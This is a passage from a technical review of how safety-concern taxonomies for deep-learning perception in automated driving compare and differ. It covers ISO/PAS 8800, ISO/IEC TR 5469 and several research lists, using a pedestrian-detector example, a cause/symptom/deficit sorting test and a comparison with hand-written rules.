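| Domain mismatch | Broader: SC-1 | Broader: generalisation | Narrower: synthetic data; operational data issues | Broader: distributional shift | Same: domain shift |
| Idiosyncrasies of model building | Absent | Absent | Narrower: poor design choices; over- and underfitting | Broader: architectural and development measures | Broader: failure analysis of offline training |
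| Uncertainty quantification | Narrower: SC-5 | Narrower: plausibility | Same: uncertainty concerns | Same: calibration and uncertainty | Narrower: confidence |
| Brittleness | Same: SC-6 | Narrower: robustness | Same: lack of robustness | Same: AI robustness | Narrower: malicious inputs |
| Incomprehensibility | Same: SC-3 | Same: explainability | Same: lack of explainability | Same: explainability | Same: transparency and explainability |
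| Misalignment of intention, specification and implementation | Absent | Absent | Narrower: inadequate planning of performance requirements | Narrower: alignment of intention | Narrower: no specification in advance |
| Safety-agnostic evaluation | Narrower: SC-9 | Narrower: efficiency | Narrower: inadequate planning of performance requirements | Same: evaluation of safety-related performance | Narrower: choice of metrics |
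| Rare cases in the long tail | Same: SC-4 | Broader: generalisation | Same: unreliability in corner cases | Narrower: out-of-distribution data | Broader: limited test coverage |

Incomprehensibility is the only row marked "same" in every column. Misalignment is the only one with no "same" or "broader" match at all.

Other reviewers would choose some of the marks differently, which could change any finding that depends on a single judgement. Priyadershi and colleagues checked for this in their own table, which scores six methods of explaining AI decisions against 19 criteria, by testing whether their conclusions would hold if any one score moved by one step. In the table above, no single change would bring another row into full agreement. The finding about misalignment is weaker, because it would be wrong if the full text of ISO/PAS 8800 contains more about "alignment of intention" than the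 heading suggests. The clause under that heading is therefore the first one to read in full.

### Label quality

Label quality is the easiest row to match. Three of the lists have an entry for it, and in all three it covers wrong or poor annotations. ISO/PAS 8800 deals with data more generally and has no separate heading for labels. This may be because its dataset life cycle, according to Abbaspour and colleagues, also applies to unsupervised learning, which uses no labels.

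Schnitzer and colleagues' definition mentions only the effect on training, while those in both Bosch lists include the effect on test results. If annotators labeled cyclists as pedestrians in the test images, a pedestrian detector that correctly ignores cyclists would score worse than it should, and a team that checked only the training labels would not know why.

Abrecht and colleagues also mention that a small amount of label noise in training may help a network generalise. Noise in test labels has no such benefit, so a team might reasonably set a stricter limit on it.

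A keyword search can still go wrong here. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, applies the standard to a traffic-sign detector and uses "label" for the class the network assigns to a sign, so a wrong label there is an error in the network's output rather than in the data.

### Brittleness

Brittleness is harder to line up because the lists divide the same problems differently. Abrecht and colleagues include weather and illumination under brittleness, as long as the meaning of the scene stays the same. Sämann and colleagues classify raindrops on the lens under robustness, but they count weather as a cause of poor generalisation when it makes the images differ from the training data. In their list, a detector's failure to spot a pedestrian in heavy rain could therefore belong to either category.

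TR 5469 has a heading only for adversarial and malicious inputs, which does not cover rain. However, Pavlitska and colleagues list "robustness-safeness" among its properties for automotive cameras. A reviewer who matched properties instead of risk factors would probably mark this row differently.

The meaning of robustness can also change between two papers from the same team. In 2023, Schnitzer and colleagues defined it as resilience to minor changes in the input. Their 2024 paper describes a lack of robustness as insufficient performance under adverse conditions, such as fog and heavy rain for a driverless train. Heavy rain changes an image more than the 2023 definition covers.

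Pavlitska and colleagues keep the five category names from Sämann and colleagues but move some of their contents. They include adversarial conditions under both generalisation and robustness, and they treat poisoned training data as a robustness problem. Two teams that cite the same taxonomy can therefore put the same attack in different categories.

For the pedestrian detector, the boundary affects which tests people run. If the robustness team tests only noise and stickers, someone else has to be responsible for testing rain images. A practical solution is to list each disturbance, such as rain, glare, blur, lost data and adversarial patches, and assign it to a named person.

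### Misalignment of intention, specification and implementation

This row has no full match, although most of the other works discuss part of the problem. Sämann and colleagues treat errors in specifying the ODD and data as reinforcing a DNN's weaknesses. Schnitzer and colleagues (2024) describe a "semantic gap" between the intended and the specified functionality, which they present as a fundamental reason why AI is hard to assure rather than as one concern among many.

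ISO/PAS 8800 deals with the problem mainly through requirements. Hawkins explains that each refined AI safety requirement must trace to its source, such as a requirement on the whole AI system, or to a possible cause of insufficiency. But *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes somebody has already turned the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into measurable performance requirements. It argues that nobody has done this for Level 3 systems, which drive by themselves but can ask the driver to take over.

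One requirement in Hawkins's example shows how easily a mismatch can arise. Where there is no stop sign, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99%" per frame. This presumably means that at least 99% of these frames should produce no false detection, but read literally, it could also permit false detections in 99% of them.

Another requirement is that the component detects stop signs in 95% of frames in which one is within 80 metres. If a test drive passes 100 signs, each visible in 40 frames, the requirement allows the component to miss 200 of the 4,000 frames. It could miss two frames at every sign, which would probably do no harm, or all 40 frames at five signs, so that the car might drive through five junctions without stopping. Hawkins starts from the acceptable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, so the requirement is meant to limit missed signs, but it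 only limits missed frames.

Abrecht and colleagues accept that intentions and requirements arguably belong to systems engineering rather than to the DNN. The other lists may omit this row because systems engineers are expected to handle it. That works only if those engineers know that a network can score well frame by frame and still never detect a particular sign.

### Divergences that come from scope

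Most of the leftovers are easier to explain than the difficult rows, because the lists set out to cover different things.

#### Hardware faults and development tools

Priyadershi and colleagues quote the cause-and-effect chain of ISO/PAS 8800, in which a triggering condition activates "a fault or a functional insufficiency". Abrecht and colleagues consider only functional insufficiencies, because they assume an otherwise fault-free system. Hawkins's worked example of ISO/PAS 8800 also leaves hardware and platform faults aside, so it has nearly the same scope as the Bosch lists.

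It is unclear which sensor problems a "fault-free" system excludes. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) assigns most hardware, calibration and software faults to ISO 26262, and environmental effects to ISO 21448. A cracked lens that lets moisture in involves both. Calibration errors caused by ageing can fall under either standard, depending on the safety analysis. Abrecht and colleagues count ageing sensors as a source of distributional shift, but a hardware engineer might record an ageing camera as faulty. Sämann and colleagues include data lost through a buffer overflow under robustness, although it looks more like a software fault.

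The Bosch lists leave out development tools for a similar reason. A bug in a training library is a systematic error, not an insufficiency, so a team using those lists needs to check its training software separately.

#### Slow inference

Sämann and colleagues give efficiency its own category. Abrecht and colleagues know of this category but treat computation time as another property to evaluate on the target computer. Schnitzer and colleagues list the hazard "missing hardware requirements", which first arises when a team scopes the project.

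These choices affect when a team notices the problem. A team that first measures speed during evaluation may find that the detector is fast enough but leaves no computing capacity for a backup network. Changing the architecture at that point could require retraining and retesting.

#### Four topics to check in every list

| Topic | Bosch lists | Sämann and colleagues | Schnitzer and colleagues, 2023 | ISO/PAS 8800 | ISO/IEC TR 5469 |
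|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree of automation | No entry | No entry; the paper assumes highly automated driving | Own hazard | Left to hazard analysis under other standards | Own heading |
| Malicious input | Under brittleness | Under robustness | Poisoning is a separate hazard; other attacks under robustness | No heading | Own heading |
| Fairness | Under data biases, 2024 only | No entry | Own hazard | A property of the AI system | No heading |
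| Learning during operation | No entry | No entry | No entry, but retraining is a response to drift | Clause on retraining and renewed approval | Own heading |

The degree of automation changes the consequences of a missed pedestrian. Pavlitska and colleagues give adversarial misclassification the worst rating for controllability because a car at Level 4 or above cannot rely on a driver. A team that moves its detector from a driver-assistance system to a driverless car should therefore repeat the risk assessment, even if the network stays the same.

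A missing entry could do the most harm when the topic is malicious input. Pavlitska and colleagues rate the poisoning of training images as highly feasible, but they give a medium rating to a sticker that makes a vehicle look like empty road, because the attacker has to get close to the vehicle. A team that takes "brittleness" to mean only stickers and noise might never check who can add images to its training set.

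Fairness mainly affects which groups of people the team scores separately in its tests. Learning during operation matters only if the manufacturer allows it.

### How matching goes wrong

#### One word with several meanings

"Bias" has at least three meanings in these works. Willers and colleagues use it for factors that are over- or underrepresented in the data. Schnitzer and colleagues restrict their entry to discrimination against groups of people and deal with other imbalances elsewhere. Abbaspour and colleagues' "freedom from bias" requirement compares types of road and weather. A reviewer who matched the three by name could conclude that a list covers fairness to people when it only covers road and weather conditions.

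"Hardware" causes a similar problem. Schnitzer and colleagues use it for whether the computer is powerful enough, while the TR 5469 clause on testing also covers random failures. Sämann and colleagues use "plausibility" for a property of the network's output, but Pavlitska and colleagues also use it for a security goal of rejecting implausible inputs.

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) warns that standards use "failure", "error" and "fault" inconsistently. It follows a software vocabulary in which an error can be a person's mistake and a fault is how that mistake shows up in the software. In ISO/PAS 8800, the order is reversed, and a fault leads to an AI error. An "error log" could therefore contain programming mistakes at one company and missed pedestrians at another.

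#### One problem with several names

"Incomprehensibility", "lack of explainability" and "black-box nature" describe nearly the same problem. "Data drift" is distributional shift over time. Schnitzer and colleagues called the entries in the same list "AI hazards" in 2023 and "AI safety concerns" in 2024. Counting these as different findings would exaggerate both the disagreement between the lists and the number of problems.

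#### One entry that covers four rows

Two entries can match the same row without being equivalent. SC-1 in the 2020 Bosch list and "lack of generalisation" both concern data that differ from the real world in some way. Each matches four rows, but they share only coverage and domain mismatch. SC-1 also covers specifiability and bias, while "lack of generalisation" also covers shift over time and rare cases.

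Broad entries can also make a list look more complete than it is. If a team using the older list marks SC-1 as addressed after collecting images from more cities, the table seems to show progress in four rows. The new images may help with coverage, but they do not correct a mismatch between the recording camera and the car's camera. The team should check each of the four rows before it closes SC-1.

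### Which differences change an engineer's work

Two entries differ only in name if the same person would do the same work at the same stage and accept the same evidence for both. The various names for incomprehensibility and drift meet this test, so a team can choose one name for each concern and record the others as synonyms. It also makes little difference whether electric scooters appear under "environmental changes" or "distributional shift", since somebody has to monitor new kinds of traffic either way.

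Splitting an entry can matter even if the total content stays the same, because the parts may go to different people, as with SC-1.

The differences over hardware faults, training tools, poisoned data and learning during operation require additional work, often by people outside the machine-learning team. If the team's main list omits one of these topics, the team should either add it or record which other document and person cover it, rather than just writing "addressed elsewhere".

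## Separating causes from symptoms, missing properties and gaps in knowledge

Entries that cover the same topic can describe different kinds of problem. Suppose a team's list for a pedestrian detector contains "too few night images", "misses people at night" and "no separate test score for night". The lack of images may explain the misses. The lack of a test score has no effect on what the detector does, although it may be why nobody noticed the misses. A team that treats all three as the same kind of problem can easily choose the wrong remedy.

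### Five bins and five questions

Burton distinguishes the causes of a DNN's insufficiency, the insufficiency itself, the wrong output and the failure of the larger system. The sorting test below takes three of its categories from this sequence and adds one for missing properties and one for assurance deficits. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) uses "assurance deficits" to mean the uncertainties that remain in a safety argument. A reviewer asks the questions from top to bottom and stops at the first yes.

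| Bin | Deciding question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Symptom | Can somebody see it by comparing the network's outputs with the scene? | The network misses a man in a reflective jacket |
| Assurance deficit | Could the team remove it completely while the network kept giving exactly the same outputs? | The test set contains nobody in reflective clothing |
| Cause | Does it lie in the data, the training or the specification, and would correcting it change what the network learns? | The training set contains nobody in reflective clothing |
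| Insufficiency | Is it a weakness of the trained network that a known kind of input turns into wrong outputs? | The network relies on the outline of the legs, which reflective strips break up |
| Missing property | Does it only name a good quality that the network lacks? | The network is not robust |

The question about assurance deficits is the most useful one for sorting entries. Wrong labels in the test set count as an assurance deficit because correcting them changes only the score, but wrong labels in the training set don't, because the team has to retrain the network to remove their effect. An entry such as "poor labels" covers both, so anyone sorting the list has to split it first.

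Insufficiencies and missing properties are harder to tell apart, since they often differ only in how specific the wording is. "Not robust" becomes an insufficiency once somebody writes down which inputs cause trouble. Burton's own analysis of a pedestrian detector has a similar difficulty. It traces some missed pedestrians to a lack of robustness, then gives the cause as the way DNNs react to minor changes in the input, which is nearly the same thing.

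### How the definitions differ

The published definitions cover different bins, which partly explains why the lists contain such different entries.

| Work | What counts as an entry | Bins covered |
|---|---|---|
| Willers and colleagues, 2020 | A direct root of a functional insufficiency, or a black-box trait that makes safety hard to assess | Cause, assurance deficit |
| Sämann and colleagues, 2020 | A systematic and latent weakness of DNNs | Insufficiency, missing property |
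| *Structuring the Safety Argumentation for Deep Neural Network Based Perception*, 2020 | A property of a trained DNN that is inherent to the technology and harms its use in safety-relevant systems | Insufficiency, missing property |
| Schnitzer and colleagues, 2023 | An underlying cause that stops an AI system from performing its intended function | Cause |
| Schnitzer and colleagues, 2024 | An AI-specific insufficiency | Insufficiency |
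| Abrecht and colleagues, 2024 | A source of a functional insufficiency in the DNN | Cause |

Willers and colleagues needed the second half of their definition to cover problems like incomprehensible behaviour, which makes a network's weaknesses harder for engineers to find but does not cause them. Abrecht and colleagues dropped this half, which placed every concern at the start of the SOTIF chain, but they kept incomprehensible behaviour on the list.

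The definition also affects what a team can claim. Schnitzer and colleagues (2024) aim to support a safety case by demonstrating the absence of AI safety concerns. This is feasible for leakage, because a simple program can search for it. But nobody can currently demonstrate that a large network is comprehensible, so a team would have to show something weaker, such as that its tests make up for the lack of explanation.

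### Sorting the fourteen concerns

Abrecht and colleagues write that safety concerns make the model more likely to produce wrong outputs, but several of the concerns they list do not meet this condition.

| Concern | Bin | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Limited specifiability of the ODD | Cause | Nobody can ask for data on conditions that nobody has described |
| Insufficient coverage of the ODD | Cause and deficit | Gaps in training data weaken the network; gaps in test data hide the weakness |
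| Distributional shift over time | Cause | The training data no longer match the street |
| Leakage in the development cycle | Deficit | The score is too high, but the network is the same |
| Insufficient labelling quality | Cause and deficit | Developers use labels for both training and testing |
| Susceptibility to data biases | Cause | Imbalances affect what the network learns |
| Domain mismatch | Cause and deficit | It can affect the training data, the test data or both |
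| Idiosyncrasies of model building | Cause | Loss, architecture and data selection shape the network |
| Uncertainty quantification | Insufficiency | The trained network is overconfident on some inputs |
| Brittleness | Insufficiency | Small input changes turn it into wrong outputs |
| Incomprehensibility | Deficit | A perfect explanation would leave every output as it was |
| Misalignment of intention, specification and implementation | Cause and deficit | The wrong target leads to the wrong network, and tests may miss the difference |
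| Safety-agnostic evaluation | Deficit | A better metric does not make a better detector |
| Rare cases in the long tail | Deficit | The concern is that nobody knows what the network will do |

Four concerns are causes, and another four are partly causes. The remaining six do not fit the narrower definition.

Leakage is the clearest of the six. If near-copies of training images in the test set inflate the score, the detector misses exactly as many people as it would with an accurate score. The inflated score can contribute to accidents by leading a manufacturer to release a worse network than it otherwise would, but the network's weakness was there before anybody measured it. Abrecht and colleagues also cite evidence that repeated use of a test set does not necessarily lead developers to choose the wrong model, even though it makes the score unreliable.

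Abrecht and colleagues call incomprehensibility a concern because of its effect on the evidence for safety. It "limits this safety argumentation" and leaves engineers with mostly statistical tests of a black box. Burton classifies a lack of explainability as an "exacerbating factor", one that makes safety measures or the search for causes less effective. Burton's classification seems more accurate than calling a lack of explainability a source of wrong outputs.

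Brittleness is difficult for a different reason. In the example of the stop sign with an adversarial patch, Abrecht and colleagues treat brittleness as the source of a functional insufficiency. But a trained network's tendency to change its output too easily is already a weakness, so it is hard to say what separate insufficiency it would cause. One possible defence is that brittleness is a general trait of DNNs, while the insufficiency is the form it takes in a particular detector. Pavlitska and colleagues suggest a deeper cause, the geometry of a network's boundaries between classes in a high-dimensional space. If they are right, brittleness is an intermediate step in the causal chain.

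Some concerns also contain entries that belong in another category. Abrecht and colleagues list detections that flicker between video frames under the brittleness concern, and late outputs under the evaluation concern. Both are symptoms, because anyone watching the output can see them.

### Checking that other people would sort the same way

Another reviewer might put brittleness under missing properties, or count rare cases as a cause because they are also missing from the training data. A team can measure this disagreement, as Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026) did in *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*. Four raters sorted 87 EU AI Act requirements on high-risk systems into those about AI risks, those about processes and those about documentation.

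The raters first practised on 21 requirements and revised their written instructions until they agreed well enough. The measure was kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck. For two raters it is

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of items on which they agree and pₑ is the share expected by chance. Practice continued until kappa reached 0.61, both for each category and on average across pairs of raters.

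Raters could give an item a second category, which would suit the four concerns that are both causes and deficits. They also marked their confidence as low, medium or high, which weighted their votes at 0.33, 0.66 or 1. Suppose two engineers are highly confident that brittleness is an insufficiency, and two are moderately confident that it is a missing property. The totals are 2 and 1.32, so brittleness is classed as an insufficiency. The raters would discuss any tie and decide together.

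With only fourteen entries, one changed vote can move kappa considerably. Sorting the entries of several lists together would give a more stable estimate. Even high agreement would only show that people can apply the questions consistently, and the resulting sorting could still be unhelpful.

### Missing properties and solutions in other lists

Abrecht and colleagues object that Sämann and colleagues list missing properties instead of sources. This fairly describes the five entries, which all begin with "lack of", but it is too harsh as a criticism of the whole paper. Sämann and colleagues discuss causes separately, under inherited and acquired reasons. They also distinguish an error of the DNN, such as a false detection, from a failure of the car, such as unnecessary braking. Their list covers one step in the chain from causes to failures of the car.

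That separation is not perfect either. Sämann and colleagues give overconfidence as an example of poor plausibility but also list unreliable confidence estimates among the errors. They also list computation time as both an insufficiency and an error.

The same objection applies to part of the list by Abrecht and colleagues. Their category of DNN characteristics contains four concerns. Two of them, brittleness and incomprehensibility, are close to Sämann and colleagues' lack of robustness and lack of explainability. The third, uncertainty, is largely a lack of reliable confidence. Only the fourth, on model building, is clearly about a source. The data category fits Abrecht and colleagues' description much better.

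Abrecht and colleagues also object to how *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) groups its topics. The paper sets out a research agenda for machine learning in general, with four areas: robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety, which includes using machine learning to defend against cyberattacks. Abrecht and colleagues point out that this list mixes part of the problem (robustness) with part of the solution (monitoring). They want to list problems and solutions separately because one monitor can help with several concerns.

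The objection is correct about the headings. Monitoring fits none of the five bins because it is a response to a problem. A team that lists "no monitor for unfamiliar objects" as a concern can close the entry by installing a monitor, even though the training data still contain no electric scooters. Robustness, which Hendrycks and colleagues describe as creating resilient models, is a goal rather than a cause.

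Hendrycks and colleagues do, however, describe problems under the headings. The part on monitoring covers overconfident predictions and backdoors, which make a model misbehave only in circumstances an attacker has chosen. Each topic has a motivation followed by research directions, so the problem is separate from the solution. The headings suit researchers choosing what to work on, but a safety team reusing the agenda should take its concerns from the motivations.

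### Locating uncertainty instead of causes

Burton and Herd start from uncertainty, which lets them avoid the question of whether every entry is a cause. They trace this uncertainty to three sources. The first is the input space and the task, because nobody can fully describe city traffic or what counts as a pedestrian. The second is the data, which are a sample of that world and may be incomplete or inaccurate. The third is the model, because it is so complex. All three can produce insufficiencies in the specification or in performance, and they also produce "assurance uncertainty", a lack of confidence in the safety argument.

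The mathematics makes the difference between a dangerous detector and a poorly understood one easier to see. Let A(i) mean that an input i satisfies the assumptions about the ODD, and let G(i, M(i)) mean that the output of the model M for that input is good enough. If P(i) is the probability of meeting the input on the road, the model is acceptably safe when

Σ P(i) over inputs with A(i) and G(i, M(i)) ÷ Σ P(i) over inputs with A(i) ≥ AC,

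where AC is the acceptance criterion. Nobody knows P(i) for city traffic, so engineers estimate the failure rate from a sample:

λ = (tested inputs with a bad output) / (all tested inputs),

counting only inputs that satisfy A. The gap between λ and the real failure rate is what the safety argument has to close.

Suppose 1% of the pedestrians a car meets are wearing reflective strips at night. The detector misses 60% of them and 0.5% of everyone else, so its real miss rate is about 1.1%. A test set without any of these pedestrians gives an estimate of 0.5%. Adding them to the test set in the right proportion corrects the estimate to 1.1% but doesn't make the car safer. Adding them only to the training set may make the car safer, but the old test set can't measure the improvement. The team needs to do both, and a list with one entry for "missing data" makes it easy to do only one.

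Errors in estimating a model's performance can be dangerous even when the test data are suitable. Experiments in *Can you trust your ML metrics?* (Herd and Burton, 2024) found that single figures for common metrics tend to overestimate it. Herd and Burton propose calculating probable bounds instead.

The uncertainty model also fits the 2024 Bosch list, whose four categories (open-world context, data, DNN characteristics, and analysis and evaluation) correspond closely to input space, data, model and assurance uncertainty. Burton and Herd's model has a separate category for gaps in the evidence, so it can include leakage and poor metrics even though they don't cause wrong outputs.

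Burton and Herd also rank uncertainties by depth on a four-level scale. The first two levels concern randomness and statistical confidence, which more measurements can often reduce. The third concerns whether the evidence is complete. At the fourth, people may not understand the situation well enough for statistical estimates to be very meaningful. Their example is an incomplete understanding of what a pedestrian is. More pictures of ordinary pedestrians would not help much, so Burton and Herd suggest requiring the detector only to find obstacles, as Salay and Czarnecki also proposed, or making more restrictive assumptions about the environment.

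The model is less useful for choosing a repair because it puts both brittle and incomprehensible networks under model uncertainty, even though a brittle network gives wrong answers and an incomprehensible one may give right answers that nobody can explain. Teams could record both the location of the uncertainty and the bin, since they provide different information.

*What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) redraws Burton and Herd's diagram with "risk" in place of assurance uncertainty. It relies on ISO 31000, a general risk-management standard that defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. By that definition, an untested detector is riskier than an identical tested one, but the two would have the same risk under ISO 26262, which ties risk to physical harm. Whether an assurance deficit counts as a risk therefore depends partly on which standard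 the team follows.

### The case for mixed lists

Deleting every entry that the sorting test does not classify as a cause would probably make the list worse. Without an entry for incomprehensibility, nobody might be responsible for finding out why the detector fails. The team might also never check whether the detector's score is related to braking if the entry for safety-agnostic metrics were removed.

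Lists are also useful as prompts. Schnitzer and colleagues modelled their 2023 list partly on the preliminary hazard lists of conventional engineering, which help people think of problems before they have analysed the system. One entry is "lack of data understanding", a gap in the developers' knowledge that can affect both data preparation and modelling. This entry would be out of place in a chain of physical causes, but it can prompt a team to discuss how well they understand their data.

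Engineers often don't know the cause when they first record an entry. Burton recommends working in both directions, from possible insufficiencies to their effects and from observed failures back to their causes. Engineers who start from an observed failure can at first record only a symptom.

Abrecht and colleagues also defend overlapping concerns on practical grounds, and they included misalignment partly to get systems, safety and machine-learning engineers to talk to each other. For that purpose, it matters little whether misalignment is a cause, a symptom, a missing property or a gap in knowledge. Adding a column for this category to a mixed list keeps these benefits and takes little extra work.

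### When mixing does harm

The harm begins when people count the entries or close them. Suppose the list for the pedestrian detector contains these four:

- The detector misses people in reflective clothing at night.
- The training set has too few such people.
- The detector is not robust to reflective materials.
- Its behaviour in rare night scenes is unknown.

All four entries may come from the same missing training images. If the team adds up risk scores, this one problem can outweigh a more serious one that appears only once. If the team collects new images and closes all four entries, it reports four successes without having tested whether the new network detects people better.

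Adding up the risks in the hazard table by Pavlitska and colleagues would count some collisions twice. They describe a lack of explainability as "not directly hazardous", but give it its own row because it can hide failures during operation. Those failures would include missed objects, which already appear in the row on generalisation. The explainability row is still useful as a reminder to make failures traceable.

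Treating the symptom can do more damage. To reduce misses at night, the team might lower the confidence threshold for reporting a pedestrian. The car would then react to more faint detections, including shadows and signposts, so ghost braking would increase. It would still miss the man in the reflective jacket if his confidence score was close to zero. Willers and colleagues note that tracking people from frame to frame can compensate for a miss in a single frame, but not for a person the network never detected.

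Measures against symptoms are still necessary because no team will remove every cause. Burton points out that some errors have fewer such measures available than others. A filter may remove many false detections, but some misses may have no effective remedy once the car is on the road, so the team has to address them in the data or the design.

Finding the cause may take several steps. Sämann and colleagues describe using heat maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a decision, to discover that a network recognises pedestrians by only some parts of the body. The heat map reduces an assurance deficit and reveals an insufficiency. Engineers must then find out why the network learned to rely on only those parts, perhaps because the training images rarely showed people with them hidden. If they close the entry when the heat map is finished, they will understand the detector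 better, but it will still miss a person whose legs are behind a parked car.

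## Deciding which concerns are specific to deep learning

Some listed concerns, such as dirt on the lens, apply to any automated car, while others, such as a badly chosen loss function, arise only because the developers trained a network. Most of the fourteen concerns listed by Abrecht and colleagues are harder to classify.

### Replacing the network with hand-written rules

A substitution test helps a team decide whether a concern is specific to deep learning. The team imagines replacing the DNN in the pedestrian detector with a hand-coded program, while the car, camera and city stay the same. The program might look for upright shapes between one and two metres tall that stand on the road and move at walking pace. For each concern, the team asks whether it would remain, change or disappear.

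The program must not contain anything learned from data. Many older pedestrian detectors also learned from labelled images, so a comparison with one of those would answer a narrower question. The hand-written program would probably be a much worse detector, since nobody can fully define a pedestrian in rules. A concern therefore "remains" if the team would still have the problem, even if it became larger or smaller.

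| Concern | Result | With hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|
| Limited specifiability of the ODD | Remains | Programmers need the description even more |
| Insufficient coverage of the ODD | Changes | Nobody needs training images, but test images can still miss parts of the city |
| Distributional shift over time | Remains | Rules written before electric scooters appeared also go out of date |
| Leakage in the development cycle | Changes | Programmers can still adjust thresholds until the test images pass |
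| Insufficient labelling quality | Changes | Wrong labels distort only the score |
| Susceptibility to data biases | Changes | The rules may favour the kinds of people the programmers had in mind |
| Domain mismatch | Changes | A new camera can upset the rules, but engineers can see which ones |
| Idiosyncrasies of model building | Disappears | There is no loss function or training |
| Uncertainty quantification | Changes | A blurred figure is still ambiguous, but learned overconfidence is gone |
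| Brittleness | Changes | A hard threshold can still flip the result, at a place engineers can find in the code |
| Incomprehensibility | Disappears | Engineers can trace each decision, though a long program takes time to read |
| Misalignment of intention, specification and implementation | Changes | The specification can still be wrong, but departures from it are ordinary bugs |
| Safety-agnostic evaluation | Remains | An average score still counts near and distant people equally |
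| Rare cases in the long tail | Changes | Engineers can work out the response to any case they think of |

If hand-written rules replaced the DNN, three concerns would remain unchanged, nine would change and two would disappear. Several of the nine would change because DNN developers use data for both building and testing, while developers writing rules by hand would use it only for testing.

Deep learning changes the problem of traceability, the ability to follow a requirement through to the part of the system that meets it. Seven of the 19 practitioners interviewed for *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* discussed traceability, describing an existing difficulty that machine learning makes worse. When a system misses a target, the cause may lie in a model, in conventional code or in how the two interact. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) explains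 that engineers can link a requirement to training data and test cases, but usually not to the elements of the model that fulfil it. They can show that the detector handles particular examples of a child behind a parked car, but not that it handles every such case.

### Eight of the fourteen, according to Abrecht and colleagues

Abrecht and colleagues decide by category. They consider concerns about open-world context and about analysis and evaluation to apply to any automated-driving component, and concerns about data and DNN characteristics to be specific to deep learning. This makes eight of the fourteen concerns specific to deep learning, but only two of those eight disappear in the substitution test.

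The two answers differ mainly because Abrecht and colleagues group concerns by their main source. Testers of a hand-written program also need labels, for instance, but labels matter most when a network learns from them. Grouping by source helps with assigning work, but it can make a problem look newer than it is.

"Specific to deep learning" also seems too narrow for the data category. A decision tree trained on labelled images would have the same trouble with leakage, poor labels, bias and domain mismatch, so a team that replaced its DNN with a simpler trained model would still have all four data concerns. In their list of machine-learning traits that affect safety, Salay and colleagues attribute errors and training on a subset of possible inputs to trained models generally. Lack of transparency depends more on the type of model, and they count neural networks among the non-transparent ones.

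### Three borderline concerns

#### Domain mismatch

A new camera affects both detectors. In a simple camera model, a person of height H at distance d appears

h = f · H / d

pixels tall, where f is the focal length in pixels. If f is 2,000, a person 1.7 metres tall at 40 metres takes up 85 pixels. With a new lens and an f of 1,000, the same person takes up about 43. The programmers of the hand-written detector can correct for this by changing one number. The DNN's developers do not know which of its features depend on size in pixels, so they have to test it again and may have to retrain it. The mismatch itself is general, and what deep learning adds is the difficulty of finding and repairing its effects.

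The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes a kind of shift more closely linked to learning. Statistical learning tends to reduce errors on common cases while allowing more on rare ones. If a new clinic brings many wheelchair users to a street, a DNN trained on ordinary traffic may make more errors there. Hand-written rules might also handle wheelchairs badly, but not because a training procedure made this tradeoff without anyone choosing it.

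#### Uncertainty estimates

Abrecht and colleagues attribute most of the difficulty with uncertainty to DNNs and some to the domain. The concern is easier to classify if a team separates how often the detector misses people from the confidence it attaches to a particular box. Testers can estimate the miss rate by counting misses, whatever the detector contains. Only the concern about confidence is specific to learning, because a DNN's confidence can fail in the same way as its boxes.

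#### Rare cases

Abrecht and colleagues place rare cases under analysis and evaluation, which makes them a general concern. This is right for the rare events themselves, since they happen to every car, but less convincing for the "unknown predictions" in the concern's title. If a perception system uses hand-written rules, an engineer who has thought of a rare case, such as a man carrying a mattress, can read the rules and work out whether the system will detect him. With a DNN, the engineer has to test an actual image, and the result may not hold for a slightly different one. About half of this concern seems to belong with the DNN characteristics.

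### Separate causes, joint analysis

Nolte and colleagues, from TU Braunschweig and several companies including Mercedes-Benz and MAN, make the fullest argument about which concerns should count as specific to deep learning. Their position paper offers reasoning and an example but no experiment.

Nolte and colleagues begin with uncertainty that affects every automated vehicle, whether or not it contains a DNN. Developers cannot foresee all the situations a car will meet, and its sensors are noisy and have limited resolution and field of view. The manufacturer therefore has to monitor cars on the road, revise its assumptions when they turn out to be wrong and, in severe cases, ground the fleet. They also treat defining the input space as a general task, although Burton and Herd had included it in their model of uncertainty in machine learning.

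They consider two things specific to AI. The first is whether the datasets are sufficient, including their labels, class distributions and coverage. The second is the character of the models, which are nonlinear estimators with up to trillions of parameters. Nonlinearity lets a large enough network approximate almost any relationship between input and output, but it also makes the models brittle. The number of interacting parameters makes them opaque, so engineers cannot assess the component's structure as they would for conventional software.

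Nolte and colleagues argue that research, standards and regulation separate AI and non-AI challenges "too stringently", citing ISO/PAS 8800 and the 2024 paper by Schnitzer and colleagues among their examples. They also call for a clear separation between sources of risk. The two positions are compatible if engineers keep the causes separate but analyse the car's behaviour once for all of them. The engineers first decide what the car must do and what would be dangerous, without assuming whether a broken part, a poor sensor or a DNN might be responsible. Analyses under ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 then start from the same safety goals.

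In their hypothetical case, a pedestrian is about to step out between two parked vehicles. The dangerous behaviour is continuing along the lane too fast to brake in time, and the safety goal is to prevent collisions with vulnerable road users. In the ISO 21448 analysis, the car cannot correctly predict what hidden pedestrians will do because nobody specified that hidden areas may contain them. The remedy is to include such areas in the car's model of the world and require the car to respond to people who may be there.

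The analysis so far applies equally to a DNN and to hand-written code. If trained models do the perception and decision-making, this analysis leads to the AI-specific requirement that the training data contain labelled hidden areas. A programmer would instead write a rule for calculating which parts of the street the parked cars hide.

The example suits the argument well because the cause lies in the specification. If the cause were an adversarial patch on a parked van, the safety goal would be the same, but most of the later work would concern the network. Nolte and colleagues acknowledge that their example is rough and that nobody has yet fully connected such an approach to the needs of AI development.

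They make four recommendations:

- Teams should work out what they can gain from standards with broad definitions of AI, and at which stage of development.
- They should study the problem carefully before choosing a technology, and share technology-neutral safety analyses as far as possible.
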